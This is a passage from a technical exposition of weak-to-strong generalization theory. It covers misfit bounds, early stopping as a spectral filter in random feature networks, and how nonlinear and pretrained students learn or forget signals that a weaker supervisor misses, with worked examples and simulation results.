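Whether this works depends on the shape of the class. In the two-direction example, the flexible student starts from (0, 0). If a short run can reach every pair of weights within some distance of the start, that distance must be at least 1 for the class to contain the target, as the theorem requires. The supervisor is closer, at a distance of about 0.89, so the class contains it too. The best fit is then the supervisor itself, and there is no gain.

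Now suppose the student learns the first feature faster, so that a short run can bring the first weight anywhere between −1 and 1 but the second only between −0.1 and 0.1. This class contains the target but not the supervisor. The best fit is (0.8, 0.1), with an error of 0.05 and a misfit of 0.09. The gain is 0.15, more than the theorem guarantees. As training continues and the limit on the second weight widens to 0.4, the best fit moves toward the supervisor and its error rises to 0.20.

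So the misfit theorem can describe the decline if something else specifies how the class grows. It is less able to describe the rise, because while the first weight is still increasing toward 0.8, the class is too small to contain the target and the theorem does not apply. A real checkpoint also may not be the best fit within any convenient class. Turning this defense into an explanation requires knowing how fast the student learns in each direction, so the theory would have to include training time.

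### Linear models from 2026

Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* that, under suitable data distributions, the gain is hard to avoid in ordinary logistic regression, a standard linear method for classification, even if the student has no more capacity than its supervisor. The result relies on stopping before convergence, as Zeinalpour and Najafi point out in their survey of mechanisms, so "nearly inevitable" does not mean that the gain is there however long the student trains.

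*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also includes the training procedure in its analysis of linear regression. The student starts with all its weights at zero and learns by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small batches. The learning rate falls in stages, and its initial value can differ from the teacher's. In a theory like this, the student depends on how it was trained as well as on which functions it can represent.

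*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) also analyzes the fully trained student but finds a different source for the gain. It shows that a student trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, can compensate for a teacher trained with too small a penalty.

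## How stopping gradient descent early filters out the supervisor's errors

With unlimited data and training time, a student that can represent its supervisor exactly will end up copying it, so any advantage must appear earlier. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calculates when that advantage appears and how large it can be, using networks simple enough that a formula describes the whole training run. Gradient descent learns some parts of the supervisor's function much faster than others. If the fast parts are mostly right and the slow parts mostly wrong, a student that stops training after the fast parts but before the slow ones will have learned the task but few of the supervisor's errors.

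### A narrow supervisor and a wide student

Both models are random feature networks, which have two layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using random weights that never change, and passes it through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer computes a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and training adjusts only the weights in this sum.

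The supervisor and the student differ only in width, the number of units. The narrow supervisor trains on unlimited true labels until its second-layer weights minimize its error, so any remaining error comes from having too few units. The student is much wider, and the proofs treat it as infinitely wide, though the results extend to finite students that are wide enough. The student's second-layer weights start at zero and follow gradient flow on unlimited inputs labeled by the supervisor.

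Medvedev and colleagues wanted to know whether a student could beat its supervisor just by being bigger, so they gave neither model any pretraining and drew both models' random units from the same distribution.

The supervisor in the earlier two-direction example is a network of this kind with a single unit. Suppose that unit computes 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the useful feature and x₂ the irrelevant one. The supervisor can then represent only multiples of (2, 1), so it can't use x₁ without also using x₂. The multiple closest to the target (1, 0) is 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), which is the earlier supervisor.

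### Deriving the filter

The student's prediction f(x) is the sum of wᵢhᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the output of the student's unit i and wᵢ is its weight. Gradient flow on squared error changes wᵢ at a rate proportional to the average of hᵢ(x)(g(x) − f(x)) over all inputs, where g(x) is the supervisor's prediction, as before. A weight therefore increases if its unit tends to be active where the student's prediction is lower than the supervisor's.

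These changes affect the student's prediction on every input. With a suitable choice of time units,

df(x)/dt = E[K(x, x′)(g(x′) − f(x′))]

where the average is over x′. The function K, the kernel, is the average of hᵢ(x)hᵢ(x′) over the student's units, and it measures how similarly those units respond to two inputs. A disagreement with the supervisor on one input changes the student's predictions most on inputs that its units treat as similar.

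This equation ties all the inputs together, but a change of coordinates separates it. Like a symmetric matrix, the kernel has eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. Each eigenfunction is a pattern of predictions across inputs, with an average square of 1, and the average product of any two is zero. They play the part of the directions in the example. Let ⟨g, e_k⟩ be the average of g(x)e_k(x), which is the amount of pattern k in the supervisor's predictions, and let b_k be the amount in the student's. Then

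db_k/dt = λ_k(⟨g, e_k⟩ − b_k)

Each direction now has its own equation. The student closes the remaining distance to the supervisor at a rate λ_k, starting from b_k = 0, so b_k = (1 − e^(−λ_k t))⟨g, e_k⟩. Adding the directions together gives the student at time t:

f_t = Σ (1 − e^(−λ_k t))⟨g, e_k⟩e_k

This is the spectral filter of gradient flow. The factor in front is the fraction of direction k that the student has learned. It reaches 63% at t = 1/λ_k and 95% at t = 3/λ_k. A direction with an eigenvalue 20 times smaller takes the student 20 times as long to learn to the same fraction.

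How quickly the student copies something from the supervisor depends only on the student's units and the distribution of inputs. The formula doesn't include the true answers, so whether the supervisor is right has no effect on the speed.

### The example over time

Suppose the flexible student in the two-direction example learns the first feature at rate λ = 1 and the second at rate λ = 0.05. Its weights at time t are 0.8(1 − e^(−t)) and 0.4(1 − e^(−0.05t)). The supervisor's error is 0.20 throughout.

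| Time t | Student's weights | Error | Misfit | Gain over supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.800 | −0.800 |
| 1 | (0.51, 0.02) | 0.245 | 0.231 | −0.045 |
| 2 | (0.69, 0.04) | 0.096 | 0.143 | 0.104 |
| 5 | (0.79, 0.09) | 0.050 | 0.097 | 0.150 |
| 20 | (0.80, 0.25) | 0.104 | 0.022 | 0.096 |
| 100 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.198 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The student's error falls below its supervisor's at about t = 1.2 and is lowest just before t = 5. By then the student has learned more than 99% of the supervisor's first weight but only about a fifth of the second. After that, almost all of the change is in the second weight, which is entirely error, and the student's error rises back toward 0.20. If the strong ceiling is zero error and PGR is computed from squared error, PGR is 0.75 at t = 5, 0.48 at t = 20 and 0.01 at t = 100.

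The misfit theorem would require the gain to be at least as large as the misfit. This fails at t = 1, when the misfit is 0.231 and the student is still worse than its supervisor, and at t = 2, although the student is ahead by then. The inequality holds from about t = 2.5 onward, and at t = 5 the gain is 0.150 and the misfit is 0.097. The misfit falls steadily for the whole run, so it can't be used to detect when the student's true error begins to rise.

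The gain depends on the student learning the useful feature faster than the useless one. If the two speeds are swapped, the student's error is 0.835 at t = 5 and stays above 0.20 at every later time, so no stopping point helps. Equal speeds don't help either, because the student is then a scaled-down copy of the supervisor. The supervisor's scale is already the best one, so the student's error falls toward 0.20 but never below it.

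Even with the better arrangement, no stopping time can remove the 0.04 of error that comes from the supervisor's low weight on the first feature, because that mistake lies in a fast direction.

### Why a narrow supervisor's errors are mostly slow

The example was constructed so that the filter would work. The filter can explain other cases only if the target lies in directions the student learns quickly and most of the supervisor's error lies in directions it learns slowly.

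Medvedev and colleagues assume the first condition by considering only targets made up of the student's first few directions. They prove the second. The reason it holds is easiest to see when the units are linear and the eigenvalues are the variances of the input directions. Each of the supervisor's units is a random mixture of all the directions, including many that are irrelevant to the target. When the supervisor combines its few units to approximate the target, the result also includes a little of every irrelevant direction. The student has so many units that their random mixing averages out, and it can learn each input direction separately.

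Their main theorem turns this into a bound on the student's error. Let L be the supervisor's error, in units where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Choose a cutoff between fast and slow directions, with the whole target on the fast side. Let λ_fast be the smallest eigenvalue among the directions that the target uses and λ_slow the largest eigenvalue beyond the cutoff. Finally, let κ be a lower limit on the share of the supervisor's error that lies beyond the cutoff, which can be calculated from the supervisor's units. For a student that stops at time T,

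student's error ≤ L × [1 − κ(1 − (λ_slow T)²)] + e^(−λ_fast T)/(2 − e^(−λ_fast T))

The last term bounds the error from stopping before the student has learned the target, and it shrinks as T grows. The first term, the error inherited from the supervisor, is close to (1 − κ)L while λ_slow T is small and returns to L once λ_slow T reaches 1. A good stopping time must make λ_fast T large and λ_slow T small, which is possible only if the eigenvalues drop sharply somewhere. In the two-direction example, κ is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, and at T = 5 the bound is 0.053, while the actual error is 0.050.

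ReLU networks have such drops when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The directions are then spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of waves of increasing frequency. Those of degree one are linear functions of the input, and higher degrees are more complicated polynomials. For inputs with d dimensions, the eigenvalue at degree k is of order d^(−k−1), as Oliveira and Paquette note. With 32 dimensions, a student needs very roughly 32 times as long to learn degree two as degree one, and about 1,000 times as long to learn degree four as degree two. (ReLU units do not learn degree three at all.) If the target is linear, everything the student copies from the higher degrees is the supervisor's error, and there is plenty of time to stop training before the student learns it.

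### How much smaller the error can be

For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's can approach zero as the supervisor gets wider. The target must be an even polynomial of degree at most k, possibly with a linear part, and the supervisor needs at least on the order of d^(2k) units. Up to logarithmic factors, the student's error is then at most a constant times L/√M, where L is the supervisor's error and M is its width, so PGR approaches 1 as M grows.

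A power of L is more informative here than PGR, which would approach 1 whether the student's error was slightly or enormously smaller than a tiny L. A further assumption, called Gaussian universality, is that the errors would be the same if Gaussian random variables with matching variances replaced the eigenfunctions. Under this assumption, the supervisor's error can't fall much faster than 1/M^1.02, so 1/√M is at most about L^0.49, and the student's error is of order L^1.49 or smaller. Researchers have checked Gaussian universality numerically in many settings, but it remains an assumption for this network.

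The linear case doesn't need the assumption and gives a student error of order L², again up to logarithms. Its inputs have a few relevant directions with variance 1 and N irrelevant ones, each with variance N^(−2/3). The supervisor has N^(2/3) units. With one relevant direction and a million irrelevant ones, for example, each irrelevant direction has a variance of 0.0001 and the supervisor has 10,000 units. The irrelevant directions have a combined variance of 100, which the supervisor can average down over its units to an error of about 0.01.

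The student should stop at a time of order log M, which here is log 10,000, or about 9.2. By then it has learned all but 0.01% of the supervisor's weight on the relevant direction, and only about 0.1% of the supervisor's weight on each irrelevant one. Its remaining error is about 0.0001, the square of the supervisor's error. The stopping time is logarithmic in M because the unlearned part of the signal shrinks exponentially, so squaring the required precision only doubles the training time.

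In both theorems, the errors of the two models go to zero as the models grow. Medvedev and colleagues also give a version in which the supervisor's error, L, stays roughly constant while the problem and the models grow together. That version guarantees that the student's error is at most 100L². This bound is smaller than L only if L is below 0.01, so it isn't useful for a supervisor with an error of, say, 0.2.

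Oliveira and Paquette later showed that the exponent of 1.49 came from the method of proof. Under a similar universality assumption, a ReLU student's error reaches order L² if the target consists of harmonics of a single degree and the supervisor is wide enough to learn them. They split the student's error into a bias, which falls during training, and a variance due to the supervisor's particular random units, which rises. If the student trains past the best time, the exponent falls from 2 toward 1, where the student's error is of the same order as the supervisor's.

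Targets of mixed degree are harder because a single stopping time may not suit all their parts. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the target is almost entirely of degree two, with a very small part of degree four. The student could reach L² on either part alone. But by the time it has learned the small part, it has also copied the supervisor's degree-four errors about the large part, so the best it can do is of order L^(5/3). If the supervisor is too narrow to represent some part of the target, no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor improvement.

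### A limit at every stopping time

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student can't do much better than L². At any stopping time,

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²/4 ≥ ¾L²

The limit holds because, under gradient flow that starts at zero, the student could never get closer to the supervisor just by scaling down all its predictions. The student therefore always lies inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor g, with its center at g/2. Because the supervisor is a best fit to the truth, its average square is 1 − L, so the radius of the ball is √(1 − L)/2. The distance from the truth to the center is √(1 + 3L)/2. That distance minus the radius is the closest the student can come to the truth, and squaring it gives the bound.

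In the two-direction example, the supervisor has an error of 0.20 and the limit is 0.034. The student's best was 0.050, and it would have reached 0.04 if it had never learned the second feature.

The limit is much more restrictive for bad supervisors than for good ones. A supervisor with an error of 0.01 could have a student with an error of about 0.0001. But if the supervisor's error is 0.9, barely better than always predicting zero, the student's error is at least 0.65, and PGR is at most about 0.28 even if the ceiling is perfect. A chain of students, each learning from the last, is also limited. Medvedev and colleagues prove that every student in it has an error of at least ¼L².

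The proof covers students with any features, random or pretrained, and several other training methods, such as penalties that pull predictions toward zero. But it depends on the student's starting point. A student whose second-layer weights come from pretraining may already perform the task well before training on any weak labels, and its error can then be far below L².

### Simulations

Medvedev and colleagues simulated ReLU networks with 32 input dimensions, a linear target, a student with 16,384 units and supervisors with 16 to 256 units. In each case, the student's error fell below the supervisor's and then rose back to it as training continued. The curve fitted to the student's lowest error for each supervisor was 1.18 × L^1.85, where L is the supervisor's error, so a supervisor error of 0.4 corresponds to a student error of about 0.22.

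The theorems don't cover these networks. The exponent of 1.49 applies only above 200 dimensions, and even for degree-two targets the guarantee requires a supervisor with on the order of d⁴ units, about a million when d is 32. The effect evidently occurs at much smaller widths.

For linear networks, they used supervisors with 128 to 4,096 units and fitted the student's error as 1.12 × L^2.03, where L is the supervisor's error. This fit is consistent with the quadratic limit even though its exponent is above 2, because over the range of errors in the simulation, roughly 0.02 to 0.09, the curve stays within about 5% of L² and so well above ¾L². A supervisor error of 0.05 corresponds to a student error of about 0.0026.

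Both fits use the student's lowest true error, so they measure what oracle early stopping could achieve.

### Why steps alone don't measure training time

Medvedev and colleagues define the t in the filter as the number of steps times the step size times the student's width. A thousand steps of size 0.01 take a student as far as 500 steps of size 0.02, provided both step sizes are small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation. Width matters because each step changes every weight, and in a wider network of this kind more weights contribute to each change in the output. After the same number of steps at the same step size, a wider student is therefore further along in training than a narrower one. Comparing students of different sizes after equal numbers of epochs may thus also compare different training times.

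Step size usually changes during a run as well. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes stochastic gradient descent with changing step sizes and measures progress by the sum of the step sizes so far, called intrinsic time. The paper uses the resulting formula to fit and predict pretraining loss curves for language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

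Under a cosine schedule, a checkpoint halfway through a run's steps has covered about 82% of the run's intrinsic time, while a separate run scheduled for half as many steps covers 50% of it. If a student's accuracy peaks at 60% of the full run's intrinsic time, the halfway checkpoint comes after the peak, and the shorter run ends before it.

Intrinsic time isn't a complete measure either. Larger steps also add more random noise from small batches, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate term. Optimizers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescale the steps for each parameter, and this can change which directions are fast.

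### What carries over to language models

This description of the filter applies when the student's features stay fixed, which is true when researchers train only a final layer and can be approximately true in full fine-tuning. If the parameters move only a little from their pretrained values, the model's output is nearly a linear function of those changes. The model then learns as if it had one fixed feature for each parameter, and the corresponding kernel is called the neural tangent kernel.

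How well this describes language models depends on how they are fine-tuned. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) make the linear approximation accurate by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. They note that without such a penalty, earlier work found linear behavior in only some fine-tuning runs. Their upper bound on the gap between the real model and its linear approximation grows with training time. If the actual gap grows similarly, the filter would describe the early rise in a student's accuracy better than the later decline.

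A fine-tuned language model also doesn't start at zero. With fixed features, the same derivation still works, but the student moves from its pretrained predictions toward the supervisor's, quickly in some directions and slowly in others. This can remove the early improvement. If the student in the two-direction example started at (0.9, 0), its error would be 0.01 before training and would only rise. Something like this may have happened to the chess students that were less accurate after fine-tuning than before.

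*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) points out that Burns and colleagues got better results from full fine-tuning than from training a final layer on fixed features. This is direct evidence that an account based on fixed features is incomplete. In Awano and Suzuki's model, the student's features become more aligned with the task as it trains on weak labels. The speed at which the student learns each direction would then change during training, so a direction it learned slowly at first could become fast.

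The theory's assumption of unlimited data is a better approximation than it may seem when training lasts a single epoch, as in reward modeling, because each step uses new examples and so is a noisy estimate of the step the student would take with unlimited data. The theory does not cover the memorization that can happen over several epochs on a small dataset.

The theory also can't explain how the decline depends on the student's size, because it assumes an infinitely wide student. Burns and colleagues saw the decline mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette expect that a finite student would need to be wider than some threshold relative to its supervisor, but they leave the calculation to future work.

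Measuring squared error also produces an early rise that may not appear with other measures. Suppose the student in the two-direction example only has to predict the answer's sign, and both features are independent and normally distributed. The share of inputs it gets wrong is then the angle between its weights and the target's, divided by 180 degrees. The supervisor is wrong on 14.8% of inputs, while the student is wrong on 1.2% at t = 1, 3.5% at t = 5 and 9.7% at t = 20. The student's accuracy is highest right after training begins and then falls, because most of the early drop in squared error came from its predictions growing to the right size, which doesn't affect their sign.

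The language models' accuracy did rise for a while before it fell. The theory can reproduce this only if there is more than one useful direction and the student learns some of them later than others.

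## How a nonlinear student learns and then forgets the harder signal

In the fixed-feature networks that Medvedev and colleagues analyzed, a student that trains for too long picks up the supervisor's errors but doesn't lose anything it had right. A student whose features change during training can also learn a useful pattern that its supervisor hasn't learned, and then get worse by forgetting it.

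In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Junsoo Oh, Jerry Song and Chulhee Yun study a linear model supervising a small ReLU network on a two-class task. They prove that the student can learn the harder signal that the supervisor misses, using only the supervisor's labels. Whether the student keeps that signal depends on how many examples it trains on. They observed the student forgetting the signal in simulation and explain why informally, but they haven't proved it.

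### Easy signals, hard signals and noise

Each input consists of three patches in random order. Two carry signals that depend on the class, and the third is random noise. Oh and colleagues compare the signals to a dog's face and tail in a photograph, and the noise to the grass behind the dog. The tail may be harder to learn because it takes up less of the picture or appears in fewer pictures.

Each patch is a list of numbers, and each class has one easy signal and one hard signal. The easy signal is always the same, while the hard signal is either a vector ν or its negative, −ν. An input can have two easy signals (easy-only), two hard signals (hard-only) or one of each (both-signal).

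The supervisor multiplies every patch by the same weights, adds up the results, and predicts a class from the sign of the total. If ν raises the total, −ν lowers it by the same amount, so the supervisor can't use both as evidence for the same class. On hard-only inputs it is wrong exactly half the time, whatever its weights are. If the two hard patches have opposite signs, they cancel and the noise determines the prediction. If they have the same sign, reversing all three patches gives an equally likely input of the same class, for which the supervisor makes the opposite prediction.

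The student has a layer of filters, each of which multiplies a patch by its weights and replaces a negative result with zero. Half of the filters count toward one class and half toward the other, and training changes only the filters' weights. One filter can therefore respond to ν and another to −ν, with both counting toward the same class. Two filters per class are enough to classify every input correctly. The student is not pretrained, so it must learn such filters from small random weights, using only the weak labels.

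### Correct labels for another reason

When an input contains both signals, the supervisor uses the easy one and almost always gives the right label. The hard signal is in the same input, so the student can learn it from that label too, even though the supervisor did not use it.

Hard-only inputs contribute little at first because right and wrong labels are equally common among them and their effects cancel. The proofs therefore require both-signal inputs to be much more common than hard-only ones.

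When data are abundant, Oh and colleagues prove that the student reaches a point early in training where it gives the true answer on every training example, including all those that the supervisor mislabeled. Its error on new inputs is also close to zero at that point. The number of steps it takes to get there is at most of order

m / (η(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²)

where m is the number of filters per class, η is the step size, p_e and p_b are the shares of easy-only and both-signal inputs, and ‖μ‖ is the length of the easy signal. This is roughly the time the student needs to learn the easy signal. The theorem covers this one stopping time and not the rest of the run.

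### How the wrong labels take over

The student minimizes the logistic loss, or two-class cross-entropy. An example's weight in each update is 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the strength of the student's output in favor of the weak label. This weight starts at about one half, falls toward zero as the student becomes confident in the weak label, and rises toward one as it becomes confident in the opposite label.

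Once the student has learned both signals, correct labels barely change it, while wrong labels change it a lot. Oh and colleagues suggest that the wrongly labeled hard-only inputs can then outweigh all the correctly labeled inputs, so that the filters start to lose the hard signal.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. In their simulation, 30% of inputs are both-signal and 30% are hard-only, or about 6,000 of each in a dataset of 20,000. The calculation assumes that all the both-signal inputs have correct labels and half of the hard-only inputs have wrong ones. Both-signal inputs contain one hard patch each and hard-only inputs contain two, so each of the three groups below has 6,000 hard patches. The calculation also ignores noise and assumes that every easy patch adds e to the student's output for the true class and every hard patch adds h. Each entry is the number of hard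 patches times the weight of their examples, with a plus sign if they strengthen the hard signal.

| State of the student | Both-signal | Hard-only, right label | Hard-only, wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (e = 0, h = 0) | +3,000 | +3,000 | −3,000 | +3,000 |
| Both signals learned (e = 1, h = 1) | +700 | +700 | −5,300 | −3,900 |
| Easy signal much stronger (e = 5, h = 0.1) | +40 | +2,700 | −3,300 | −560 |

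If all three groups kept their influence, a negative total would shrink the hard signal only to a level that still gave the right answer, because two thirds of the hard patches have correct labels. But the labels of the both-signal inputs agree with the easy signal, which keeps getting stronger, and the student soon fits these inputs so well that they hardly affect the updates. That leaves the hard-only inputs to determine the hard signal, and their labels are right half the time. The hard signal then shrinks until it is too weak to outweigh the noise patch, and the student does no better than guessing on hard-only inputs, like its supervisor.

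In simulations, the student sometimes ended up even less accurate than its supervisor. Oh et al. call the decline somewhat surprising, because the student has plenty of data and a perfect solution exists.

### Why scarce data can protect the gain

A student with few examples can also reduce its loss by memorizing the noise patches. Each noise patch belongs to a single example, so fitting it mostly changes the student's output on that example. The patches are easy to memorize because they are large. In the simulation, their squared length is about 20, compared with 0.16 for the easy signal and 0.12 for the hard one. The student can learn these much smaller signals only because they recur in many examples.

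This memorization helps preserve the hard signal. The student fits right and wrong labels alike through their noise patches, so both kinds of example lose weight in the updates at similar rates. Correctly labeled hard patches therefore continue to outweigh mislabeled ones, and the hard signal keeps growing until the student has fitted all the weak labels. New inputs have different noise, so the memorized noise does little harm on them and the overfitting is benign.

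If the dataset is too small, the hard signal stays too weak to stand out from the memorized noise, and the overfitting is harmful. The outcome depends on the ratio

n p_b²‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d)

where n is the number of examples the student trains on, ‖ν‖ is the length of the hard signal, d is the number of dimensions and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension. Above a certain constant, the student's error on hard-only inputs shrinks exponentially as the ratio grows. Below another constant, its overall error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs.

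A gain is still possible in the harmful case, because the supervisor's error is only about half the share of hard-only inputs. If 30% of inputs are hard-only, the supervisor is wrong on 15% of all inputs, while under the theorem the student's error could be as low as 3.6%.

Both results hold from the time the training loss becomes small until a very large number of steps, so early stopping isn't needed in the benign case.

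### Three dataset sizes in simulation

The simulation used 2,000 dimensions. A linear supervisor could reach an accuracy of at most 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, by getting all the easy-only and both-signal inputs right and half of the hard-only ones. The actual supervisor, trained on 5,000 true labels, reached 0.851.

With 75 weakly labeled examples, the student fitted every label and ended close to the supervisor's accuracy. It ended above the supervisor with 2,000. The run with 20,000 is the one that peaked and then declined. The ratio for benign overfitting is about 0.5 with 75 examples and 13.5 with 2,000, so those two runs differ in the direction the theory predicts.

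The boundary between scarce and abundant data is harder to check. By the theory's formulas, leaving out constants and logarithms, data is scarce below about 110 examples and abundant above about 540. The run with 2,000 examples is above both figures but behaved like the scarce case. The proofs also require more dimensions than the square of the supervisor's number of examples, which is 25 million here. So the simulation shows that the three outcomes can occur well outside the conditions of the proofs, but the theorems can't be used to predict the dataset size at which the decline begins.

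Oh and colleagues also trained the students for different lengths of time, with 2,000 epochs on the two smaller datasets and 10,000 on the largest, where the student took longer to converge. In batches of 256, that is roughly 2,000 and 16,000 steps for the smaller datasets and 780,000 for the largest. The only student that declined was also the one that trained by far the longest. The theorem for scarce data implies that more training would not have removed the middle student's gain, but the simulation doesn't test this.

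The peak can come very early in such a run. The formula for the stopping time, leaving out its unknown constant, gives about 2,800 steps, which is less than 0.5% of the longest run.

### A test on altered digits

Oh and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made the digits 4 to 9 faint by multiplying their pixel values by 0.02, and replaced the border of every image with random noise. They then joined images into pairs whose digits were both even or both odd, and the task was to classify each pair as even or odd. A pair could have two bright digits, two faint ones or one of each. These match the three types of input in the theory.

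The supervisor was a network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 examples with true labels. The student was a larger convolutional network, a type designed for images. The table gives the mean test accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Student's examples | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 (0.45) | 84.62 (3.95) | −1.44 |
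| 1,000 | 85.93 (0.13) | 88.34 (1.28) | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 (1.50) | 88.46 (2.85) | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 (0.52) | 87.44 (2.73) | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 (1.39) | 86.55 (1.22) | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls as the dataset grows. Oh and colleagues consider this consistent with a move from harmful to benign overfitting and then to abundant data. But the results vary widely between runs, and only the gain at 1,000 examples is clearly distinguishable from zero. The student's accuracy falls by 1.8 points from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the decline is suggestive but could be partly due to chance.

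This experiment varied the amount of data but trained every student for 300 epochs, with one full-dataset step per epoch. The table therefore can't show whether the students with 2,000 or 2,500 examples were more accurate earlier in training. Testing the theory's account of forgetting would require measuring their accuracy at intermediate steps, preferably with separate scores for pairs of faint digits, where the theory predicts accuracy will drop.

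A student's final accuracy can also fall with more data even when its accuracy doesn't peak during training. Zeinalpour and Najafi, who always train their linear students to convergence, found this in simulations with 400 features. In one simulation, the student overtook its teacher at about 17 teacher-labeled examples, and its advantage must disappear by 400 examples. They suggest that an intermediate training time might similarly be best, but leave the question open.

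### What a short run keeps from pretraining

The student in Oh and colleagues' model has to learn the hard signal from weak labels, whereas a language model may have learned it already during pretraining. The risk for the language model is that it forgets the signal while learning the rest of the task.

Moniri and Hassani study this case with a target that is the sum of two functions, each depending on one direction in the input. The easy function has a linear trend, so moving along its direction tends to raise (or lower) the answer, and gradient descent can detect this immediately. The hard function has no such trend. For example, the square of a number is the same for 3 and −3, so it has no overall slope.

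They compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are fairly simple but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is difficult but carries over from other tasks. In the model, the teacher starts from random weights and learns only the easy direction. The student starts with weights already partly aligned with the hard direction, as a stand-in for pretraining, and trains on the teacher's labels.

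The theorem covers only one step of gradient descent. After that step, the student's weights are aligned with the easy direction and still aligned with the hard one. Moniri and Hassani remark that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard direction, but they don't prove this or estimate how many steps it would take. The teacher also takes only one step, so the result doesn't rule out that the teacher would learn the hard direction with more training.

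Awano and Suzuki extend the analysis to many steps. In their model, the true reward is a sum of functions for different tasks, each with its own direction. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a subspace of s dimensions, where s is much smaller than the full dimension d, but hasn't identified the direction itself. The weak supervisor has learned only one task, called the target. Awano and Suzuki describe the student's training as feature elicitation, because the weak labels help the student find a direction within a subspace already identified in pretraining.

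The theorem sets the length of training in advance at about s^1.5 steps, up to logarithmic factors, with a new input at each step. By then, a constant fraction of the student's neurons for the target task have aligned closely with the right direction. A second result bounds how much alignment the neurons for other tasks have lost by that point. This bound holds if the other tasks have either enough neurons relative to the target task or a small enough share of the reward.

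Awano and Suzuki present the second result as a theoretical justification for early stopping. It shows that a run of this length is safe for the other tasks, but not that a longer run would be harmful, which is also needed to explain why stopping matters. In their simulation, s was 128 and training lasted 10,000 steps, about seven times s^1.5. The neurons for the other task stayed almost perfectly aligned throughout, while many of those for the target reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

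For comparison, Awano and Suzuki trained the same student on true labels for the target task. The neurons for the other task drifted toward the target's direction, reaching an alignment of about 0.8 with it before the target's own neurons had converged. However, nearly all the weakly supervised student's inputs came from the target's subspace and its training applied a nonlinear transformation to the labels, whereas the other student's inputs came from all d dimensions and its training used the labels as they were. The comparison therefore doesn't show that weak labels are better at preventing forgetting. Awano and Suzuki note that other training methods, with explicit regularization, could probably avoid the forgetting.

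The student is also stronger than the supervisor in a different sense in this model, because it learns the target task and keeps its features for the other tasks, which the supervisor never had. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will learn the target direction more accurately than the supervisor, since the supervisor's errors limit the accuracy the theorem can guarantee. A test on the target task alone, like those Burns and colleagues used to compute PGR, might not detect the student's advantage.

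Both papers use a correlation loss, which rewards the student for outputs that rise and fall with the labels. Under this loss, a label's weight in the update doesn't depend on how well the student already fits it. Wrong labels therefore don't gain influence as the student improves, so the forgetting in these papers can't arise in the way that Oh and colleagues describe. In Awano and Suzuki's comparison, the student forgets because its neurons turn away from their old direction and toward a new one. Both papers measure the alignment of the first layer's weights, not the accuracy of the student's predictions. Neither analysis covers training of the second layer, which could make the student stop using a feature that its first layer keeps.

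Yao and colleagues' simulated student beat its supervisor in a short run but lost the advantage in a long one. They also prove a theorem for training in which the student sees each example once and the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. If pretraining puts the student close enough to the truth and the supervisor's bias is small enough, the student stays in a region around the truth for the whole run with high probability. In their tests on Pythia and OLMo, they trained each student for a single epoch to limit overfitting and changed only a final layer on top of fixed features, so these tests could not show how a pretrained model's features change during fine-tuning.

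## Which label errors the student comes to copy

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce students of very different accuracy. A student has to memorize random errors one at a time, but it can learn systematic errors as a rule and repeat them on new inputs. Its true accuracy is therefore much more likely to fall late in training if the supervisor's errors are systematic.

### Memorized errors and learned errors

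One way to tell memorized label errors from learned ones is to leave an example out of training. Suppose a photograph of a deer is labeled "horse". If models call it a horse only after training on it, they have memorized the label. If they do so without having seen it, they have learned the mistake from other photographs.

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) ran this test in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*. They trained 1,500 image classifiers, each without a different random 30% of the examples under study. Paid workers had labeled the images and got about 17% of the labels wrong. For comparison, the researchers generated artificial errors that confused the same classes equally often but ignored what was in each picture. When the models hadn't trained on the errors, they predicted more of the human ones than the artificial ones. Many of the human errors formed clusters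 of similar images, such as a group of deer that workers had called horses. The models often failed to learn the artificial errors at all.

Human errors also lowered accuracy more than artificial ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced these labels, reports that an ordinary network trained on them reached 85.0% accuracy, about 6 points less than with artificial errors of the same kind. The difference was 9 points with a worse set of labels, 40% of them wrong, but only about 1 point on a task with 100 classes. The paper concludes that networks memorize human errors more easily, but it counts any confident wrong prediction on a training image as memorized. That measure can't distinguish memorizing an error from learning a rule that produces it, whereas leaving examples out of training can.

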